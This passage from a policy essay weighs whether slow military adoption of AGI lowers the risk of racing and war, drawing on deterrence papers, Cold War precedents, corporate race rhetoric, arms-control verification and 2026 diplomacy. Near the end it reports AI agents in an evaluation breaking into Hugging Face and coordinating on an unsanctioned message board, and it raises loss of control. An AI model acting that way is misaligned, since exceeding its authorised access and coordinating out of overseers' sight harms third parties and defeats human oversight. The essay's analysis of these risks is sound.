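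The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first mover's lead to last. Clark explains that the risk falls if AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the military, because leaders may feel they still have time to catch up. This is the best support in the literature for the claim that slow adoption makes the world safer. But the risk depends on what leaders believe, so slow adoption would be almost as dangerous as fast adoption if everybody expected it to be fast.

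Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, assumes in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that major militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. But he thinks the true pace matters less for stability than what decision-makers believe about it. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

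He also describes a scenario in which China has little interest in attacking. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because they expected China to be better at using it. They would want American research to continue so they could steal the results. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In this scenario, believing that adoption matters more than invention would directly lower the risk of war but would not reduce spying.

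A long and visible delay also gives the trailing state more time to attack. The possible attacks Mueller lists include missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage and the assassination of researchers. Some would be cheap and hard to trace, so a state might try them even with a small chance of success. If the leading state took ten years to adopt AGI, a rival could try repeatedly. These attacks would probably achieve less than stopping the AGI from being built, because the developer could keep copies of the finished model in several places.

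In their 2025 paper on superintelligence strategy, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a doctrine based on the threat of such attacks, called "mutual assured AI malfunction" by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under this doctrine, rivals would sabotage any state that aggressively sought to dominate through AI, using methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argued that the leading AI powers were already in this position, and that fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from racing for a monopoly.

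*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into separate claims. The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and the second is that China will then resort to sabotage to avoid this. Slow adoption bears on the first claim. If Chinese leaders thought the American military would need a decade to use a superintelligence, they would have less reason to risk a war to prevent its creation. But American leaders who knew this would have less reason to fear sabotage, so the doctrine would do less to deter them from racing.

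American analysts have started to discuss preventive strikes as a practical option. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, urged the government to study how it might stop China from reaching AGI first, including by bombing data centres. He also wanted officials to consider the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during an existing war, so this is weak evidence that a state would start a war to stop AGI.

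In her chapter of the same collection, political scientist Sarah Kreps sees a different danger in a slow transition. She argues that the riskiest period is the one before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do or intend. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could be safer, provided governments and companies can see enough of each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power.

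Kreps's argument depends heavily on that condition because, as she acknowledges, states racing for an advantage have strong reasons to hide their progress. Her argument is still a problem for anyone who finds a long adoption lag reassuring. If each side spent ten years secretly connecting AGI to its forces, neither would know how far the other had got for that whole decade.

Officials may not have settled beliefs about whether AGI would give its owner a lasting first-mover advantage. In RAND's crisis exercises on a Chinese breakthrough, participants wanted the US government to be able to assess this quickly, according to *Infinite Potential*. People who asked for such an assessment might change their minds if it showed that the advantage would take years to arrive. But they would be asking in the middle of a crisis, when the evidence would be hardest to gather.

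### The German bomb, the missile gap and Star Wars

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the Manhattan Project. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it might lead to extremely powerful bombs. The United States launched the project in 1942. Early that year, German army officials had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany never made a comparable effort. In November 1944, American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were far from having a weapon. The Manhattan Project continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

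German and American expectations about the atomic bomb had opposite effects. Germany invested less in the bomb because it expected a long delay, as the adoption-lag argument would predict, although the delay it expected was in building the weapon, not in learning to use it. The Americans raced because they feared Germany would build one quickly. They continued after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, since by then they had spent heavily and could use the weapon against Japan.

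The "missile gap" began with a forecast made after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes soon after taking office. In September 1961, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviet Union expanded its own force and had overtaken the United States in intercontinental missiles by about 1970. It had other reasons to build them, but the false alarm helped produce the kind of competition Americans had feared.

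The Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed "Star Wars", raised similar expectations without starting a full race. In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", partly through defences that might include lasers in space. Soviet leaders were alarmed at first, and their engineers worked on countermeasures and space weapons, including an orbiting laser station whose prototype failed to reach orbit in May 1987. But Soviet scientists, including Andrei Sakharov, argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat the American system. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped making limits on the American system a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the two countries signed that December. The United States ended the programme in 1993 without deploying a space-based defence.

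Soviet leaders had come to doubt that Star Wars would arrive soon or work when it did. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, so it is hard to know how much these doubts mattered. Star Wars is the most encouraging of the three cases for people who want to reduce the pressure to race by showing that AGI's military benefits will come slowly. But Soviet leaders had independent experts they were willing to listen to, and they could see that the Americans had not built a working system. A government facing a rival's secret AGI project might have neither advantage.

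### Whether military AI is an arms race

Competition over AI may not be an arms race in the usual sense. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which two comparable rivals are in an arms race when competition between them makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Spending normally grew about 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew more than 10%, and sometimes 20% to 25%. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic example.

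By this test, military AI was far from an arms race. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7% of the total. Private companies were spending much more, but Scharre points out that most of their money wasn't going into weapons.

The Pentagon's own AI budget request, which covers less than Bloomberg's count, rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year before inflation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon wants nearly $30 billion for AI computing infrastructure. That is six times Bloomberg's figure for 2020, although the two numbers cover different things, and about 3% of the roughly $1 trillion that the White House requested for all national defence in fiscal 2026.

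Wallace's test applies to total military spending, and its result has become less clear. The American budget request for 2026 was 13% higher than the year before, or about 10% after inflation. China's official defence budget rose 7.2% in 2025. American growth is near Wallace's threshold, while China's is above normal but below the threshold. Much of the American increase was for ships and missile defence, so even if the two countries are entering an arms race, AI is still too small a part of the budget to explain it.

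Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. A security dilemma can do harm even without large military budgets. German interest in chemical weapons during the First World War grew partly from fear of French work on poison gas, and the weapons both sides acquired added to their soldiers' suffering without giving either much advantage. Scharre's main worry about AI is that states will cut corners on testing. Schedule pressure can cause this even without a close rival, as it did with the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, and that problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000.

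The spending test also misses a race to AGI itself, because companies pay for most AGI development. A government could encourage that race by approving data centres, loosening regulations and restricting chip exports while keeping its military AI budget small.

### Companies and the race narrative

Companies have promoted the idea of a race with China for years, according to Transformer, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu and colleagues published in April 2026 as *When the Chips Are Down*. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get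 ahead.

Opponents of regulation have made the same argument. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission on the government's AI plan, and used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction and for permission to train models on copyrighted work.

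Some of the people who warned about the race also made money from it. Palantir won Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion. Scale AI, which Wang ran, received one worth $249 million in 2022. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

These motives make the companies' statements poor evidence about what AGI would do for an army, though they don't prove that anyone is wrong or insincere. Aschenbrenner, for example, may have invested in chips because he believed his own forecast. Mueller notes that companies and individuals seeking investment have strong incentives to exaggerate AGI's military potential, and that they influence public perceptions more than the US government does. Transformer's account may itself be biased, since it discloses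 that its main funder has close links to Anthropic, one of the companies in the story.

A long military adoption lag would do little to weaken these motives, since companies would still have civilian customers and would benefit from lighter regulation immediately. Companies can even use slow adoption as a sales pitch. Wang told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest and most effectively will win. This is close to Horowitz and Kahn's view, but it also supported the case for hiring Wang's company, Scale AI.

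Companies also disagree about how to win the AI race. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both positions rely on the idea of a race, and each suits the company's business.

### What Washington is racing for

Biden administration officials became increasingly worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, giving whoever had it first a lasting advantage. Transformer links this worry to the administration's efforts to keep advanced chips from China. This case is good evidence that expectations can shape policy before the capability exists.

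The Trump administration kept describing AI as a race, although some of its officials rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called that idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, defined winning as the world running on American technology instead of China's. A government can therefore keep racing after its advisers stop expecting AGI soon, because it can choose a different goal. This doesn't quite show that states race towards AGI even when they expect militaries to take a long time to adopt it, since Sacks was describing a race for markets.

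The Trump administration sent mixed signals about AI competition with China in autumn 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* records that in September Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. That month the administration was preparing for a visit by Xi Jinping and had yet to decide on China's access to advanced chips and how to regulate Chinese open models, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence. In early November, Reuters reported that Trump didn't mind guardrails on AI as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

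China's public plans support this sense of urgency less. Its five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also reports no concerted government move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would probably need.

American officials could accept all of this and still want to stay ahead. Trump's condition for guardrails is about how far ahead or behind the United States is in AI, and that would not change if an army were slow to use a new model.

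## Whether slow adoption leaves time for agreements

Rivals could agree on limits after the first AGI is built and before anybody's armed forces can use it decisively. Even if leaders expect AGI to change the military balance slowly, they still have to use that time to negotiate.

This could work because armed forces can't easily hide everything they do to field a weapon. To put an AGI in charge of drone swarms, an army would have to buy the drones, build bases for them, teach new doctrine and hold exercises. China's military posted more than 9,000 requests to suppliers in two years, and satellites can photograph exercises. A rival that saw these steps could propose a limit, such as a cap on drones near a border, before the swarms were ready.

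Governments also need time to notice the danger and negotiate:

time to spare = adoption lag − time to notice − time to agree

Suppose the lag is ten years, a rival needs two years to notice what is happening and the talks take five. That leaves three years to put the limits into effect. But if AGI sped up its own adoption and cut the lag to 4.6 years, as in the earlier example, the agreement would come more than two years too late.

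### Agreements before and after deployment

Five years is a realistic figure for the talks, judging by three Cold War and post-Cold War cases.

| Weapon | Governments raised the problem | In service | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1986 | Never widely | Ban adopted October 1995, in force July 1998 |
| Missile defences | 1967 | Soviet system under construction by the mid-1960s | Treaty signed May 1972 |
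| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | United States 1970, Soviet Union mid-1970s | Ban on land-based versions signed January 1993, never in force |

Blinding lasers are the best example of a weapon banned before armies came to depend on it. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and nine years later governments banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The Chinese arms maker Norinco was already marketing one by then. The ban left armies free to use lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, so they gave up very little, far less than they would by giving up AGI.

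The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences only after construction had started. At a summit in June 1967, American leaders urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits. He refused, and the Soviet Union kept building a system around Moscow. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty that allowed each of them two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site. The defences needed huge radars that took years to build and were visible from satellites, so slow and visible fielding left time for a deal.

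Time for talks may not be enough to produce an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union were already holding arms talks when the United States put its first missiles with multiple warheads into service in June 1970. The United States wanted on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. Satellites could count missiles but couldn't see how many warheads each one carried, and a treaty on AI-controlled drones would face the same difficulty with their software.

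### The arms-control "dead zone"

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI is an even harder case. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine a system closely to tell which it was. But AI is used in so much of a country's economy and armed forces that close inspection would expose other secrets.

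Nuclear power doesn't have the second problem, because an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. But to check a limit on an AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, and from these they could learn where an army was vulnerable or how a company had built its best product. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that states will often prefer to compete even when all of them would gain from restraint.

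More time doesn't solve this problem by itself. An inspection that would reveal too much in the first year after AGI would probably still do so in the ninth. Slow adoption would help only if fielding AGI gave inspectors something less sensitive to look at.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the opposite effect on many weapons. With small changes, a drone network that monitors crops could scout a battlefield, and they think AI could cut the time for such conversions from months to hours. AI also removes some features that make military equipment recognisable. A warship without a crew needs no cabins, so a navy could put missile launchers on a self-steering cargo ship that looked like any other.

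### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

According to Vaynman and Volpe, governments can choose to reverse this trend. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the missiles easy to tell apart from the rockets, although neither country did it to help inspectors.

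Vaynman and Volpe propose that a small group of leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to create such differences deliberately. Its members might have to put cryptographic watermarks in military AI, run it on special chips or isolated networks, and make its decisions auditable. They would supply military AI or security guarantees only to countries that followed the same rules. Vaynman and Volpe model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members attach safeguards to their nuclear exports.

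Companies might join an agreement to keep their government customers or to avoid being shut out of a market. American chemical firms had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The proposed watermark identifies a system as military, but inspectors can't use it to verify that an unmarked system is civilian. A state could show them its marked systems and run an unmarked copy elsewhere.

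The cartel might also have little leverage over outsiders. Vaynman and Volpe themselves doubt that one dominant country could control AI, because it lacks the choke points found in technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. A country the cartel refused to supply could also download an open-weight model and adapt it.

More fundamentally, the cartel depends on assumptions that people who favour racing reject. Vaynman and Volpe say it is possible only if the first state to reach AGI doesn't gain a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. They add that no member should be able to keep a secret lead for long. Someone who expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would therefore have no reason to trust the cartel.

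A long adoption lag supports the first of these assumptions, because a state that broke the rules would need years to turn its AGI into military power, giving the others time to respond. But the lag could also give that state years to prepare in secret. Vaynman and Volpe expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies lead AI development. That expectation has looked less reliable since December, when Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models.

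### What inspectors could see as AI enters service

Integration does leave some traces. The Pentagon already needs separate clouds for its secret AI work, and isolated networks with their own hardware are among the signs that Vaynman and Volpe want. A rival might find a building that houses these networks, but it couldn't tell from outside whether the models there were drafting contracts or planning air strikes.

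Weapons are easier to observe than software, so a treaty could limit the number of drones, launchers or uncrewed ships regardless of how intelligent they were. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never formally took effect, applied a version of this idea to bombers. Bombers equipped with long-range cruise missiles had to differ visibly from other bombers in ways related to carrying those missiles, so that each side could count them by satellite.

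A similar rule might work for large missiles and aircraft, but less well for small drones, which are hard to count and resemble many civilian models. It wouldn't work for hacking or codebreaking, which may need no new equipment. These uses are the hardest to inspect. They also need little integration, so militaries can adopt them fastest and governments would have the least time to negotiate over them.

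Waiting could make agreements harder to reach even in the easier cases. Vaynman and Volpe think the opportunity for their cartel is probably narrowing as AI becomes more embedded in military and civilian systems. An air force can fairly cheaply design a new drone to follow a rule about separate chips, but it would resist rebuilding 50,000 finished ones. Slow adoption is therefore most useful to governments that start negotiating early, before their armed forces know exactly what they would be giving up.

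### Dangers that don't wait for an army

Slow military adoption leaves time for agreements before AGI changes the military balance, but not before AGI poses other dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper, lists three dangers for a country that races: a rival might overtake it, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI. Slow adoption would delay the first and could reduce the second, but it would not affect the third, because an AI could escape control in the laboratory that trained it.

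The paper cites an incident from July 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. These agents were far from able to overpower a state, but they could do harm without any armed force adopting them.

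Theft and misuse can come just as early. A spy could copy an AGI on the day its training ended, and a terrorist who obtained it could ask for help with a pathogen without waiting for a procurement process. A government that counted on a rival's army needing ten years to adopt AGI might have no time to prepare for these dangers.

Racing rewards developers who skip precautions, which adds to the danger of losing control. The paper argues that even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them could decide the outcome for everyone.

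The paper also argues that a ban on developing superintelligence probably would not hold. States might not accept the monitoring it would require, and better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware eventually. States could therefore lose the chance to control who develops it while their armies are still learning to use it.

Cooperation on safety research may be easier, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The paper suggests bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as a first step.

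Sharing safety research could help a rival's military in a way that sharing nuclear locks mostly did not. Militaries adopt AI slowly partly because they do not trust it, and commanders would accept an AGI sooner if they knew it would follow orders. A method for making AGI reliable could therefore shorten a rival's adoption lag. Avoiding a catastrophe may well justify that risk, but a government focused on the military balance would notice it.

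### Preparing without an agreement

A state can also use the delay to make itself harder to harm, which doesn't require its rival's consent. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, proposed in April 2026, takes this approach and draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient to disruption and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. There would then be less to gain from an attack, whichever country reached AGI first.

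In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that each disperse, conceal and harden its own. He also wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. He expects the transition to be gradual, partly because validating scientific discoveries and manufacturing new goods take time, so many advantages will take years to become tangible.

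Resilience is expensive, as Mueller explains in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state pays most of the cost up front, for stronger physical and cyber security and for duplicate facilities. These measures can also slow its AI progress, which a government that badly wants to be first will dislike. Protecting only some of the industry may achieve little, because an attacker can attack whatever remains exposed. Private companies own most of the American industry and may refuse to become less efficient to guard against a danger they don't believe in.

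Most of the protections in the Rideout strategy, such as a second data centre, add resilience without threatening anyone. But the part that deals with enemy forces could worry a rival, because new weapons for defeating Chinese drones might look like preparation for a war.

Resilience depends less on a long lag than a treaty does, but it still takes time because operators have to build spare facilities, replace weak encryption and practise working without their usual systems. The Rideout strategy also doesn't restrict the pace of AI development, so developers would still need separate precautions against losing control of their models.

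### What governments have done so far

Most of the diplomacy has produced broad declarations, and the United States and China have seldom signed the same ones. In February 2025, 58 countries signed a statement in Paris calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

Diplomacy on AI picked up in 2026. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, French President Emmanuel Macron urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an "international forum" to draw up rules. Newsday (2026) reported that a Trump administration directive had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful model the week before, and that this overshadowed the discussion.

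On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France was not among the first to sign the call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* ("Call for stronger control of AI"). The UN Security Council met to discuss AI two days later, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists that meeting among the steps that led to its own declaration.

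Governments and companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, share information about serious incidents and set up early warning systems. Developers also promised to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training. The text mentions the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of its misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention armed forces. It therefore addresses dangers that can arise as soon as a model exists, but not the military balance.

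Accounts of who signed differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) ("Some countries and technology companies sign declaration on AI safety") reports that the declaration remains open to new signers, which may explain why the number of governments grew.

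All the lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc points out. Even full compliance would not stop the United States or China, the two countries at the centre of the racing argument, from building or using AGI.

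On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The much simpler ban on blinding lasers took nine years. Governments can move faster when they are frightened, but a framework agreed in one year would probably have to leave detailed inspection for later.

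In November 2024, the United States and China agreed on one point about military AI when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up a system it relied on, and neither can easily check that the other is keeping its word. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions whether every nuclear power would respect such a limit, since a weaker state that was losing ground might want its nuclear response to be automatic. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.

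The known contacts in 2026 were mostly about commerce and technology, including the inconclusive talks on distillation in Chengdu and the preparations for a visit by Xi.

Palantir's announcement about Claude gave China about 15 months' public notice before the model's reported use in Iran, but China and the United States did not agree on any limits for AI in conventional targeting in that time. Claude was a useful addition to an existing system, not a decisive weapon, so neither government had much reason to hurry. They might try harder to reach an agreement on AGI, but they would also have more to lose by giving it up.
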